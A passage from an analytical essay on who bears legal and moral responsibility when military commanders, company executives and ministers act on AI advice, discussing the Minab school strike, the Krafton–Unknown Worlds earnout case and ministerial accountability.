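In the case of Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo, the Yugoslav tribunal held that recklessness could be enough for criminal liability. The Rome Statute generally requires intent and knowledge, which many lawyers read as excluding recklessness. *Recklessness Intent and War Crimes* (2021), which reviews the tribunal's decisions on targeting and command, treats the matter as unsettled.

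This produces an odd difference between two equally careless generals. The first fails to notice that his targeting officer is deliberately putting clinics on the target list, and the ICC could convict him because he should have known. The second fails to notice that his software has put a clinic on the list by mistake, and approves the strike himself. He isn't guilty of attacking civilians, because that crime requires more than negligence. An army that replaces targeting officers with software might therefore reduce its generals' risk of prosecution without making them more careful. The effect is probably small, since few targeting officers deliberately commit war crimes.

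### The duty to check and the state's debt

Negligence matters more under the rules on precautions. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective. The United States has not joined the Protocol, but according to Rona's *The Iranian School Strike* (2026), it does not dispute that a similar rule binds every state as customary law. Rona, who worked on the Rome Statute's definitions of crimes for the International Committee of the Red Cross, explains that the drafters deliberately left out a crime of failing to take precautions because they thought the standard too vague for criminal punishment. An attack may therefore be illegal even if nobody who took part in it committed a war crime.

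What is feasible depends on the time available. The officer on The Cove describes a commander who receives an AI recommendation from an allied force, with a confidence score of 0.94. The commander has ninety seconds to decide, including thirty for the legal officer's review. One question proposed for the legal officer is whether evidence independent of the AI identifies the target as lawful. That is a good question, because rechecking the same recommendation verifies very little. If the commander can't answer it in ninety seconds and the target isn't urgent, waiting is feasible. If the army has arranged its work so that nobody ever has longer than ninety seconds, the commander may have done everything feasible in her position even though the state has not.

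A state is responsible for violations by its armed forces and owes reparation for them. The victims' government doesn't have to show that any particular soldier meant harm. It also doesn't matter whether an error began in a database, in software or in an officer's judgment, which makes state responsibility much better suited to cases involving AI advice than criminal law is. But it is hard to enforce, because the International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and victims' families usually depend on their own government to bring a claim.

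State responsibility also doesn't cover harm from lawful acts. If the general had checked the clinic properly and still been mistaken, the state might have broken no rule and would owe the families nothing. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed filling such gaps with "war torts", modelled on the civil law that lets people injured in accidents claim compensation. Her 2016 proposal would make states pay for serious violations by autonomous weapons even when no individual had committed a crime. In 2022 she extended the idea to civilian harm from lawful acts of war, with or without AI.

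Her proposal would help families who now have to prove wrongdoing with evidence that the attacker keeps secret. It would also give states a financial reason to keep their target records up to date. One objection is that governments might come to see dead civilians as an expense, though they can already do so and often set the price themselves. A more serious difficulty is that the states that launch most air strikes would have to agree to pay.

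### What the United States may owe for Minab

The fullest official findings on Minab come from the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran, a group of independent experts set up by the UN Human Rights Council. In September 2026 it found reasonable grounds to believe that American forces had struck the school and committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. According to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the experts concluded that the building was the intended point of impact and ruled out a stray missile or damage from an attack on the neighbouring base, partly because missiles hit the school more than once.

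The mission has a strong case that the United States broke its duty to verify the target. Besides the painted walls and play areas, The Times of Israel's *UN mission* mentions school signs and pre-strike satellite images that appear to show children in the courtyard. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) and Amnesty International's *USA/Iran* also concluded that American forces had failed to take all feasible precautions, and Rona thinks they "almost certainly" failed to do so. The duty to take precautions is the most secure ground for a claim because it doesn't require proof that anyone meant to hit a school.

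The findings have limits. The mission is not a court, and "reasonable grounds to believe" is a much lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. In UN Geneva's *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran* (2026), the mission's chair, Sara Hossain, tells the Human Rights Council that investigators had no access to Iran and that the findings captured only part of what had happened. The mission asked American officials for information and a meeting, but received no reply.

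The American government responded to the report mainly by attacking the Human Rights Council, the institution behind it. White House spokeswoman Anna Kelly said that the council had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. The State Department noted that the administration had withdrawn from the council and said it gave the findings no credibility. The Pentagon said only that its own investigation was continuing. President Donald Trump, who had first blamed Iran, said in June that "nobody did that on purpose" (Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*). That may well be true, but it answers only the charge that Americans set out to kill children, not the charge that they failed to check the building.

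If the United States broke the rule on precautions, it owes full reparation, which could include compensation, medical care for the survivors and a public acknowledgement. Whether anyone is guilty of a war crime is a separate question. In *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*, Amann and Dannenbaum (2026) examine whether the available evidence shows a violation of humanitarian law. They leave American accountability for the strike to a second article, *The United States' Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II*. Keeping these questions apart seems wise, because readers who see "war crime" in a headline may think investigators have identified a criminal.

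### What any individual may be guilty of

The mission found more than a breach of precautions. According to Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026), it concluded that "the US acted wilfully", meaning recklessly. It said that the failure to update the records and verify the building went "beyond mere negligence", and that the United States had known of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object. Truthout's *UN Inquiry Finds US Strike on Minab, Iran, That Killed 123 Children* adds that the experts relied partly on statements in which Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed measures to protect civilians.

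A prosecutor has to prove that a particular person was reckless. The analyst who noticed changes at the site, the people who chose the targets and the officials who cut the civilian-harm teams may together have known enough to make the strike reckless, but criminal courts don't normally convict one person on the basis of what several people knew between them.

Lawyers have also criticised the mission's reasoning. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) rejects it in its title, and Rona's *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* (2026) argues that the experts could have said more to make a convincing case. One difficulty is the label "indiscriminate". Rona wrote in March that lawyers normally use it for an attacker who is indifferent to what he hits. The people who aimed at the school seem to have cared which building they hit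 but were mistaken about what it was. The mission would presumably answer that these people were indifferent to whether the building was civilian.

According to Amnesty International, if American forces failed to recognise the school, that would indicate gross negligence. If they knew that a school stood beside the base and attacked without precautions, such as waiting until night when it was empty, it says they would have recklessly launched an indiscriminate attack. The mission's view lies between these, since it accuses the United States of knowing about the risk but not about the school itself. Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* agrees that a failure to take precautions isn't itself a war crime, but argues that this failure was so obvious that targeting staff could hardly deny accepting the risk. But staff who expected Maven to flag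 old records could have missed the error without accepting any risk.

The evidence made public so far would leave a prosecutor with gaps for each group.

| Possible defendant | Evidence against them | What a prosecutor would still have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts who kept the record | The building had looked different for about ten years | That one of them realised it might be civilian and consciously left it on the list |
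| Staff who reviewed the target | They could have requested a recent image | That they suspected the record was wrong |
| Commanders who approved the list | They had the authority to remove the site | That they knew the records were unreliable, although the analyst's note never reached them |
| Officials who set policy | They cut civilian-harm teams and demanded a very large first attack | That they knew such strikes were likely to result, and that the cuts contributed to this one |

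Commanders could be liable under command responsibility only if a subordinate committed a crime, so the doctrine would not apply if all their subordinates were merely negligent. But the duty to punish continues after the strike. Suppose the Pentagon's inquiry found that a targeting officer had recognised the school and said nothing. A superior who had the power to discipline him but suppressed the finding instead of acting on it could be liable, even if she had never heard of Minab before the strike. Withholding a report from the public would not be enough to make her liable, because her duty is to act against the offender.

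Rona thinks the people who set the policies may be easier to prosecute than those who carried out the attack. Those who carried it out would be criminally liable only if they knew their orders were unlawful or if the orders were manifestly unlawful. Hegseth had denounced "stupid rules of engagement", and Rona thinks a prosecutor could use such words against him with proof that they changed the rules and led to the strike. There is no such proof so far, and a civilian-harm review might not have caught the error anyway.

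No international court is likely to try anyone, because neither Iran nor the United States has joined the ICC. Rona looks to the US War Crimes Act, which covers violations of parts of the 1907 Hague Regulations. Article 27 of those regulations requires attackers to take "all necessary steps" to spare certain buildings as far as possible, including those used for religion, art, science or charity. He argues that a school is similar enough to these to count, so failing to take adequate precautions to spare one is a war crime under American law. The argument is ingenious, but Article 27 does not list schools, and a court would probably hesitate to stretch a law that can carry the death penalty. Rona notes that the possibility of a death sentence also removes any time limit on prosecution, so a future administration could bring charges that this one won't.

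A lesser charge, dereliction of duty, may fit better. Orenstein (2026), in *When Intelligence Fails*, points to Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the American military's criminal code, which covers this offence. In a passage that Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Minab revisited* (2026) reproduces, he explains that a prosecutor would have to prove only that an officer had a legal duty and culpably neglected it. This fits what the public evidence suggests much better than a charge of attacking civilians does. An analyst whose job was to review the site could be guilty of it, as could an officer who approved targets without the checks his orders required. The penalties are far lighter than for a war crime, which the families might find insulting after 157 deaths, but they would punish the person for what he or she actually did.

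In March the military upgraded the Pentagon's inquiry to a "15-6" investigation, a formal army procedure whose findings could lead at least to disciplinary action, according to Prospect's *The US missile attack on a school in Minab* (2026). Outsiders may have to wait for its evidence, and Trumbull (2026) warns in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict* that this body of law can't give the public the clarity it wants straight after an attack.

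### Flight 655, Kunduz and Kabul

Earlier American cases give some idea of what happens to individuals after a mistaken attack.

| Attack | Deaths | Action against individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Iran Air Flight 655, 1988 | 290 | None |
| Hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, 2015 | 42 | Administrative measures against sixteen people, no criminal charges |
| Family home in Kabul, 2021 | 10 | None |

The *Vincennes*, the warship that shot down Flight 655, carried Aegis, an automated combat system that tracked aircraft and could guide missiles to them. Its crew was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, and fired at the airliner about seven minutes later. Aegis correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but crew members, who had mistaken it for an F-14 fighter, told their captain, Will Rogers, that it was descending towards the ship. The system's information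 was more accurate than the crew's account of it, so the crew did not err by trusting a machine too much. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci rejected a recommendation to censure one officer, and Rogers later received a medal for his period in command.

The United States paid the families under a 1996 settlement of Iran's case at the International Court of Justice. Without admitting legal liability, it agreed to $300,000 for each wage-earning victim and $150,000 for each of the others. At those rates, unadjusted for inflation, compensation for the deaths of 123 children and 34 wage-earning adults at Minab would total $28.65 million. That money would matter to the families, but it is trivial compared with the cost of a war, so payments on this scale would do little to make a government more careful.

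In Kunduz, an American gunship fired on a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières for about half an hour. The charity had given the military the hospital's coordinates, and the building was on a list of places not to attack. But the crew had taken off early without a full briefing, and some of the aircraft's communications failed. When the aircraft's targeting system pointed to an empty field, the crew looked for a building that matched a description from Afghan forces and chose the hospital. The military disciplined sixteen people, including a general, with measures such as reprimands and removal from command. Investigators found violations of the law of armed conflict but no war crime, because nobody had intended to attack a hospital. *Mistakes in War* (2024) notes that commentators widely criticised the outcome. Some argued that recklessness should have been enough for a war crime.

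The Kabul strike took place during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan. Drone operators followed a car for about eight hours, believing that its driver was preparing a bomb for Islamic State. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The missile killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children. The air force's inspector general, Sami Said, found confirmation bias and poor communication but no violation of the law. The Pentagon announced in December 2021 that it would discipline no one. It offered the family condolence payments.

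The three cases are too few to support a general rule, and other mistaken attacks may have ended differently. They also don't show that the military protected guilty people. Prosecutors should not charge someone with a war crime for an honest mistake, and losing a command can end an officer's career. But the consequences for those involved matched the severity of the harm very poorly. The attack that killed the most people brought no discipline. Only one attack did, and in that case investigators had documented breaches of procedure and could identify who committed them.

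The Pentagon maintains that humans, not AI systems, decide whom to strike. Its 2020 AI principles require people to "remain responsible for the development, deployment, use, and outcomes" of its systems. If humans made the decisions at Minab, no officer there can excuse himself by claiming that Maven chose the target. But humans also decided to fire on the airliner, the hospital and the car in Kabul, and none of them faced a criminal trial. A human decision makes it possible to hold someone responsible, but investigators still have to establish who decided, what that person knew and which duty they neglected. The Pentagon has not yet published its findings on these questions for Minab.

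## Company executives

The chief executive in the Delaware case left a much clearer public record than anyone involved in the Minab strike, because his messages to colleagues and some of his exchanges with ChatGPT became evidence at trial. Vice Chancellor Lori Will describes them in her opinion of 16 March 2026 in *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc*. She sits on Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears many of America's most important company disputes without a jury.

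### The earnout and the chatbot's plan

In 2021 Krafton, a South Korean games publisher, bought Unknown Worlds, the American studio that makes the game *Subnautica*. It paid $500 million at once and promised an earnout of up to $250 million, depending on the studio's revenue. Krafton would owe $3.12 for every dollar of revenue above $69.8 million in the studio's best four consecutive quarters, so revenue of about $150 million would earn the full amount. Between those two revenue levels, Krafton would lose money in the short run on every extra sale. The contract therefore left the studio's founders, Charlie Cleveland and Max McGuire, and its manager, Ted Gill, in control of its operations, including when to release a game. Krafton could dismiss them only for a serious cause, such as intentional dishonesty.

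In May 2025 Krafton's finance staff forecast that releasing *Subnautica 2* that August would trigger an earnout of $191.8 million, about twice the studio's value in Krafton's analysis. Changhan Kim, Krafton's chief executive, had led the acquisition and feared that paying would make him look like a "pushover". He told Cleveland that the payment could reduce the studio's book value, and that he would have to be accountable for that. Kim expected blame for a loss to his own company, which gave him a reason to make the studio's former owners bear it instead, even though the threat of blame is supposed to make leaders careful about harming others.

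On 2 June Maria Park, Krafton's head of corporate development, warned Kim that Krafton would probably still owe the earnout even if it dismissed the three managers for cause, and that it might face a lawsuit and damage to its reputation. Kim then consulted ChatGPT, which also told him that the earnout would be difficult to cancel. At its suggestion, he formed a task force called Project X to negotiate a deal on the earnout or take over the studio. ChatGPT also wrote a strategy in case the negotiations failed. Will found that Krafton "followed most of ChatGPT's recommendations" over the next month.

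| ChatGPT's advice | What Krafton did |
|---|---|
| Present the dispute as being about quality and the fans' trust | Posted a message on the studio's websites without its knowledge, falsely saying that the founders were considering an invitation to lead the new game |
| Lock down the rights to publish the game | Took control of the studio's access to Steam, the largest online shop for its PC games |
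| Prepare materials for a legal defence | Sent the founders a letter of demands and collected evidence about Cleveland's film projects |

When the negotiations stalled, Krafton's head of strategy told Kim that a takeover might be easier. Kim replied, "Set a date." Four days later, on 1 July, Krafton dismissed Gill and both founders.

Kim was already considering dismissals when Park warned him against them, and ChatGPT's strategy, as quoted in the opinion, doesn't recommend dismissing anyone. CNA, a Singaporean broadcaster, nevertheless reported that Gill's removal was part of a takeover plan "hatched by ChatGPT". It is hard to know what else the chatbot contributed, because Kim deleted relevant chat logs, as he admitted at trial.

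Kim seems to meet both conditions for culpability, at least for the breach of contract. He had the authority to stop the plan and about a month to do it. He also knew the main risk, because Park and ChatGPT had both told him that the earnout would be hard to escape. He was therefore in a very different position from the general, whose software gave him no sign that a supposed barracks was a clinic.

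### A ruling about a contract

Some news reports drew a broader lesson from the judgment. Gioino (2026), in *A gaming CEO asked ChatGPT how to avoid paying a $250 million* in Fortune, says Will noted that executives are expected to exercise "independent human judgment" and not outsource good-faith decisions to an AI. Will's opinion neither relies on this principle nor mentions it, and the words "human judgment" don't appear in it. Tom's Hardware's *South Korean company following ChatGPT management advice forced to backtrack by court* makes a similar statement, but presents the principle as implied in the United States and says the main issue was the breach of contract. Gioino also writes that Kim bypassed his legal team, but Will found that he had involved the legal department by the end of May.

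*How a Buyer's AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy*, by the lawyers Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger (2026), likewise describes the ruling as one about a breach of the purchase agreement. Krafton first said it had dismissed the three men because they wanted to release the game too early. During the lawsuit it dropped this reason and argued instead that the men had hidden how little the founders were working and had downloaded large amounts of company data. Cleveland was spending only about four hours a week on studio business, mostly on a possible film. But Will found that Krafton had known about the founders' reduced roles and accepted them. She thought the downloads were wrong but not intentionally dishonest, because the men had made them to protect the studio's work. Krafton would presumably have lost on the same grounds if Kim had written the plan himself.

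ChatGPT mattered mainly as evidence. *The CEO's Chatbot History At Trial* (Levine and Medina, 2026) says that Kim's queries and his use of the answers helped to establish Krafton's motive and to show that its stated reasons were a pretext. *How a Chatbot Broke Up a Corporate Marriage*, by the law firm Zuckerman Spaeder, adds that an executive's conversation with a lawyer is privileged, so the other side usually can't demand to see it, but courts may order him to hand over the same conversation with a chatbot. A chatbot could therefore make it easier to hold an executive to account, as long as he doesn't delete the record.

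Will ordered Krafton to reinstate Gill, give him control of the game's release and restore his access to Steam. She extended the earnout period by 258 days to make up for the time he had been away. She didn't order Krafton to reinstate the founders, but allowed Gill to bring them back as advisers. The studio released an early version of the game in May 2026, and it sold more than 4 million copies.

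The two sides settled in July. Engadget's *Messy Subnautica 2 saga ends with Unknown Worlds CEO departing again* reports that Krafton will pay bonuses to all the studio's staff over three years, and that Gill has left again by mutual agreement. Gill said the team would be "compensated significantly more" than under the original deal. If he is right, the plan cost Krafton more than keeping its promise would have. The settlement ended the case before a second trial on damages. Since Krafton was the only defendant, no court ruled on whether Kim had failed in his own duties.

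### Relying on advice

Courts usually examine an executive's own duties when shareholders sue on the company's behalf. In Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, the business judgment rule protects most decisions in these suits. Judges presume that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed that they were serving the company. A shareholder who claims that directors were not properly informed must normally prove gross negligence. The rule doesn't excuse a company that breaks a contract, so it could not have protected Krafton.

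South Korean law probably governs Kim's duties to Krafton, because Krafton is a Korean company. According to the legal guide Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2026* (2026), Korean courts protect directors who gather and review enough of the reasonably available information, reasonably believe that the decision is in the company's best interest, and act in good faith, unless the decision is significantly unreasonable. This can protect a director whose decision loses money. Kim gathered information from Park and from ChatGPT, so a shareholder would have a stronger case challenging how he used it. Korean companies can also cap most directors' liability at six times their annual pay, but according to Chambers, the cap does not apply to intentional or grossly negligent failures.

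The best-known American case on uninformed approval is *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985). Jerome Van Gorkom, who headed the railcar-leasing company Trans Union, arranged to sell it for $55 a share, well above the market price. His board approved the sale at a two-hour meeting after he spoke for about twenty minutes. The directors had not read the agreement and did not ask how he arrived at the price. The Delaware Supreme Court held that they had been grossly negligent. The price may have been good, but the directors didn't know enough about the company's value to judge. A board that approved three hundred dismissals after a short presentation of an AI system's scores could face the same criticism.

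The Trans Union directors also argued that they were entitled to rely on Van Gorkom's presentation. Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation law fully protects directors who rely in good faith on company records or on reports by its officers and employees. It also covers advice from "any other person" whom the company selected with reasonable care, if the directors reasonably believe that the matter is within that person's expertise. The court replied that a report must deserve "good faith, not blind, reliance".

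A chatbot is unlikely to count as an expert under this section, because the law doesn't treat software as a person. No Delaware court seems to have decided the point. Directors would be safer relying on an employee who had used the software, understood its limits and vouched for the result, but this would protect them only if the employee could judge the result. If the employee merely copied it into a memo, the directors would in effect be relying on the software, and they could probably discover this by asking a few questions at the meeting.

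Even relying on a real expert doesn't always protect directors. In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), a case about Disney's huge severance package for its president, Michael Ovitz, the Delaware Supreme Court listed several ways shareholders can defeat this defence. They can show, for instance, that the directors did not actually rely on the expert, or that the directors missed an issue so obvious that missing it was grossly negligent whatever the expert had said. The second argument would be useful against a board that accepted AI scores without asking how the system treated people on sick leave.

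Section 141(e) covers only directors and members of board committees. A chief executive who sits on the board can use it for decisions he makes as a director, but a finance chief who doesn't sit on the board can't use it. She could still argue that her reliance was reasonable and therefore not grossly negligent. The outcome might often be the same, but she would be less certain of it in advance. This seems backwards for AI advice, since officers probably use these systems more often than directors do.

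Few of these claims cost individuals much. The Trans Union directors settled for $23.5 million, but an insurer and the buyer's owners paid nearly all of it. The next year Delaware allowed companies to exempt directors from paying damages for careless decisions. In 2022 it extended this to senior officers, except for claims made on the company's behalf. In *Outside Director Liability* (2006), Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner found thirteen cases since 1980 in which outside directors of American public companies, meaning directors who were not also managers, had paid anything out of their own pockets.

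### The duty of oversight

Executives can also do wrong by failing to notice what is going on. Since the *Caremark* decision of 1996, Delaware directors have had to make a good-faith effort to set up a system that informs them of serious risks, and to respond to the warnings it produces. In 2023 Vice Chancellor Travis Laster extended this duty to officers in a case about McDonald's. Shareholders alleged that David Fairhurst, its global head of human resources, had ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment and had harassed employees himself. Laster held that an officer must watch over the area he runs, which for a chief executive is the whole company, and report serious warnings to his superiors.

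Suppose several managers tell a head of human resources that the company's AI system is scoring people on sick leave as unproductive. Under the McDonald's decision, she would have to investigate or tell the chief executive. Shareholders who sued her would have to prove bad faith, such as knowingly ignoring the complaints, rather than carelessness alone. This test is closer to the Rome Statute's rule for civilian superiors than to its stricter rule for military commanders, who can be liable for what they should have known. Her duty protects the company and its shareholders, so employees dismissed because of their scores would have to rely on employment law.

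Shareholders seldom win oversight cases, and the one against Fairhurst ended without a finding that he had breached his duty. But in 2021 a Delaware judge allowed shareholders to sue Boeing's directors over two crashes of its 737 MAX aircraft, partly because the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. Boards that depend heavily on AI could learn from this by making someone responsible for telling them when the AI goes wrong.

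### Laws that name an executive

Some laws go further and hold individual executives responsible for other people's work. John Park, the defendant in *United States v. Park* (1975), was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse, warned him, and later found rodents there again. Park said he had assigned the cleaning to staff he trusted. He was convicted and fined $250, and the Supreme Court upheld the conviction because he had the authority to prevent or correct the problem and had not done so. Prosecutors did not have to prove that he intended the violation or knew about it, but he could have defended himself with evidence that he was powerless to prevent it. The law therefore dropped the knowledge condition but kept a form of the control condition.

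Prosecutors have used this doctrine sparingly, mostly in cases about food, drugs and medical devices, though there is no official count. Three executives of Purdue, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin, pleaded guilty under it in 2007 and avoided prison. Two egg producers, Jack DeCoster and his son Peter, were each sentenced to three months in prison in 2015 after their eggs caused a large salmonella outbreak. An executive order of May 2025 discouraged federal agencies from pursuing criminal cases over regulations that require no proof of a guilty mind, which may make such prosecutions even rarer.

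The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of each American public company to certify its financial reports. They must state that, as far as they know, the report contains no material falsehood, and that they have evaluated the company's internal controls. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report can go to prison for up to ten years, or up to twenty if the false certification is willful. A chief financial officer who honestly certifies figures that an AI system got wrong would not be guilty of this crime. But because she also certified that she had evaluated the controls, she could be asked how anyone in her department would have caught the error.

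Criminal convictions for false certification have been rare. Richard Scrushy, head of the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive charged under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. A jury acquitted him in 2005, although HealthSouth's former finance chief had pleaded guilty to certifying false accounts. The Act also lets the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) recover an executive's bonuses when misconduct forces a company to correct its accounts, even if the executive had no part in it. Maynard Jenkins, the former head of the car-parts retailer CSK Auto, returned $2.8 million under this rule in 2011. The SEC had not accused him of taking part in the fraud, so this is a fairly pure case of vicarious responsibility. It seems acceptable because he only gave back money that he might not have earned if the accounts had been right.

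Britain introduced its Senior Managers Regime for banks in 2016, after a parliamentary commission complained that bankers had escaped responsibility for the financial crisis by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. It now covers most financial firms. Each senior manager has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can punish the manager, but they must prove that the manager did not take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take. The government had planned to make managers prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but abandoned this before the regime began.

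| Rule | Must the executive have known about the problem? | What can clear the executive |
|---|---|---|
| *Park* | No | Being powerless to prevent it |
| Sarbanes-Oxley, criminal certification | Yes | Honestly believing the report |
| Sarbanes-Oxley, recovery of bonuses | No | Very little, once misconduct has led to corrected accounts |
| Senior Managers Regime | No, if reasonable steps would have prevented it | Having taken reasonable steps |

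The case of Carlos Abarca, chief information officer of the British bank TSB, most resembles reliance on AI advice. In 2018 TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, and many people could not use their accounts properly for weeks. A sister company, Sabis, had built the system and assured TSB that it was ready. In 2023 the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority fined Abarca £81,620 because he had not made sure that TSB properly checked those assurances, which depended partly on Sabis's own suppliers. He was required to find out what the assurances were based on, though not to understand all the code. An executive who buys an AI system could reasonably face the same requirement.

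Abarca's fine seems to have been the only one for failing to take reasonable steps in the regime's first seven years. In 2018 regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower, but that was for something he did himself. The small number of fines doesn't prove that the regime has failed, because managers who know exactly what they are responsible for may take more care. But they may also just keep better records of their care, and it's impossible to tell which from the number of fines.

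### Dismissal

A board can dismiss a chief executive without proving that he did anything wrong, and some people think executives are paid partly for this risk. The invented head of AI decisions, whom a company hired to take the blame, was an extreme case. Some evidence supports a milder version of the idea. Florian Peters and Alexander Wagner found in *The Executive Turnover Risk Premium* (2014) that chief executives in more volatile industries were more likely to lose their jobs, and that those who faced a higher risk of dismissal were paid more.

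But the risk of being fired is too small to explain most of their pay. Lucian Taylor, in *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?* (2010), put the rate of dismissal in large American companies at about 2 percent a year. If a chief executive who earns $15 million a year would lose $30 million by being fired, the risk costs him an average of $600,000 a year, or 4 percent of his pay. He might want more than that because he dislikes risk, but hardly enough to account for the other 96 percent.

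Boards also dismiss people for things they don't control. In *CEO Turnover and Relative Performance Evaluation* (2015), Dirk Jenter and Fadi Kanaan examined 3,365 changes of chief executive between 1993 and 2009. They found that a forced departure was roughly twice as likely when the whole industry's performance fell from among the best to among the worst. Boards may be blaming chief executives for bad luck, which would make dismissal a poor guide to culpability. Or a crisis may reveal weaknesses that good times had hidden, in which case dismissal would be a reasonable way of choosing someone better suited to the job.

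Dennis Muilenburg was chief executive of Boeing when two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software that relied on a single sensor repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Rethink Responsibility in the Age of AI* says that Boeing swiftly dismissed him, but the dismissal came more than nine months after the second crash. He received no severance pay but left with about $62 million in pension benefits and shares. In 2022 he paid $1 million to settle the SEC's charge that he had misled investors about the aircraft's safety, and he neither admitted nor denied the charge. He lost far less than the families did, but his public disgrace may still have worried other chief executives.

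The same article argues that removing one person rarely deals with the deeper causes of a failure. It points out that Boeing's safety and quality problems persisted until a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight in 2024, and that another chief executive then left. The example only partly supports the argument. Boeing's engineers corrected the software, and regulators required the changes before letting the aircraft fly again. The panel came off because workers had not refitted four bolts, which was a different fault. But both faults got past Boeing's own checks. Muilenburg's successor, David Calhoun, had been on Boeing's board since 2009, so appointing him was unlikely to change how the company dealt with safety.

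The evidence from financial results is slightly more favourable. Diane Denis and David Denis (1995), in *Performance Changes Following Top Management Dismissals*, found that profits tended to improve after a forced departure. However, boards usually dismiss executives after unusually bad years, so some of the improvement would probably have happened anyway. Profits are also a poor measure of whether a company has become safer or fairer.

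Whether dismissing an executive corrects a fault depends largely on where the fault was. If a chief executive ignored good advice, as Kim did, a successor might listen to the same colleagues and act differently. If an AI system scored people on sick leave as unproductive and nobody in the company knew, the successor would get the same scores. The board would have to find out how the system produced them, and might need the dismissed executive's help to do so.

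## Presidents, ministers and other political leaders

Voters sometimes remove presidents and prime ministers for bad luck, as boards do with chief executives. A civilian leader can be criminally liable for ignoring clear signs of war crimes by subordinates, but most bad political decisions break no law. A minister who stops families' benefits because an AI system counted one-off back payments as regular earnings has probably committed no offence. People still expect more of her than of a private person who made the same mistake, because she used the public's power and the families could not go to a different government.

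### Officials and leaders

In *Politics as a Vocation*, a lecture published in 1919, the German sociologist Max Weber contrasted the honour of an official with that of a political leader. An official who thinks an order is wrong should object, but if his superior insists, he should carry it out "exactly as if the order agreed with his own conviction". Weber thought the apparatus of government would fall to pieces without this discipline. A leader's honour lies in "an exclusive personal responsibility for what he does", which he may not reject or pass to anyone else.

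Weber observed that the experts in a Prussian ministry were far better informed than the minister, and more powerful in routine business. Princes had faced the same difficulty earlier, as they came to depend on trained officials. They asked councils for memoranda and counter-memoranda, with reasons for the majority and minority votes, and then decided with the help of a few personal confidants. A minister today could similarly ask people who haven't used the AI system for the best case against its recommendation.

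A minister who says "The system recommended it" is talking like an official by Weber's standard, although nobody ordered her to accept the recommendation. The standard would be too harsh as a test of culpability, because a leader can be wrong through no fault of her own. It makes more sense as a rule about answerability, under which she must defend the decision as her own, though she can argue that she had good reason to trust the analysis.

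### Explaining, correcting and resigning

Parliamentary systems apply this idea through ministerial responsibility, which in Britain is a convention, not a law. According to the Institute for Government's *Ministerial accountability*, ministers must explain to parliament what is happening in their area. They may also have to correct a failure or apologise for it, and ultimately they should resign if something has gone seriously wrong.

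AI advice affects each of these duties differently. The minister can't explain why the families lost their benefits if nobody can reconstruct how the system classified their income. She can restore the payments, but she may need the supplier's help to correct the fault. She can resign without understanding the system, but her resignation may leave parliament less informed, since her successor can truthfully say that he wasn't in office at the time.

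The best-known British resignation of this kind followed the Crichel Down affair of 1954, in which officials had mishandled the disposal of farmland that the government had taken for a bombing range. The home secretary, Sir David Maxwell Fyfe, then described four kinds of case to show when ministers must answer for civil servants. The House of Lords Constitution Committee's *The accountability of civil servants* reproduces them. A minister must protect an official who carried out her explicit order or acted properly within her policy. If an official makes a mistake that doesn't seriously affect policy or anyone's rights, the minister accepts responsibility although she wasn't personally involved. She need not defend an official who behaves reprehensibly without her knowledge, but she must still account to parliament for what went wrong. An error in benefits software fits none of these categories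 exactly, because it may involve no misconduct but can seriously affect people's rights. It would still be strange if the minister had to explain less about such an error than about an official's misconduct.

David Allen Green, a legal commentator, is sceptical of the doctrine of ministerial responsibility. Sir Thomas Dugdale, the minister who resigned over Crichel Down, said he was taking responsibility for his civil servants' failures, but papers released later suggest that it suited him to say so. Green concludes that ministerial responsibility can be "a shield and not a sword". Weber's history gives this view some support, since monarchs wanted a minister to answer to parliament partly so that they could avoid party attacks. A minister could use an AI system as a shield too, by apologising for having trusted it and never explaining why she wanted to cut benefits so quickly.

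Lord Carrington's resignation as British foreign secretary in 1982 is a better argument for the practice. His department had not expected Argentina to invade the Falkland Islands. Carrington acknowledged a serious failure in his area, and an official inquiry later declined to blame the government for the invasion. A leader who reasonably relied on bad advice might do the same without claiming to be guilty.

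### Two scandals over automated decisions

Two governments have already had to answer for decisions about benefits made by automated systems. Unlike today's AI advisers, those systems could not argue for a policy or respond to questions about it.

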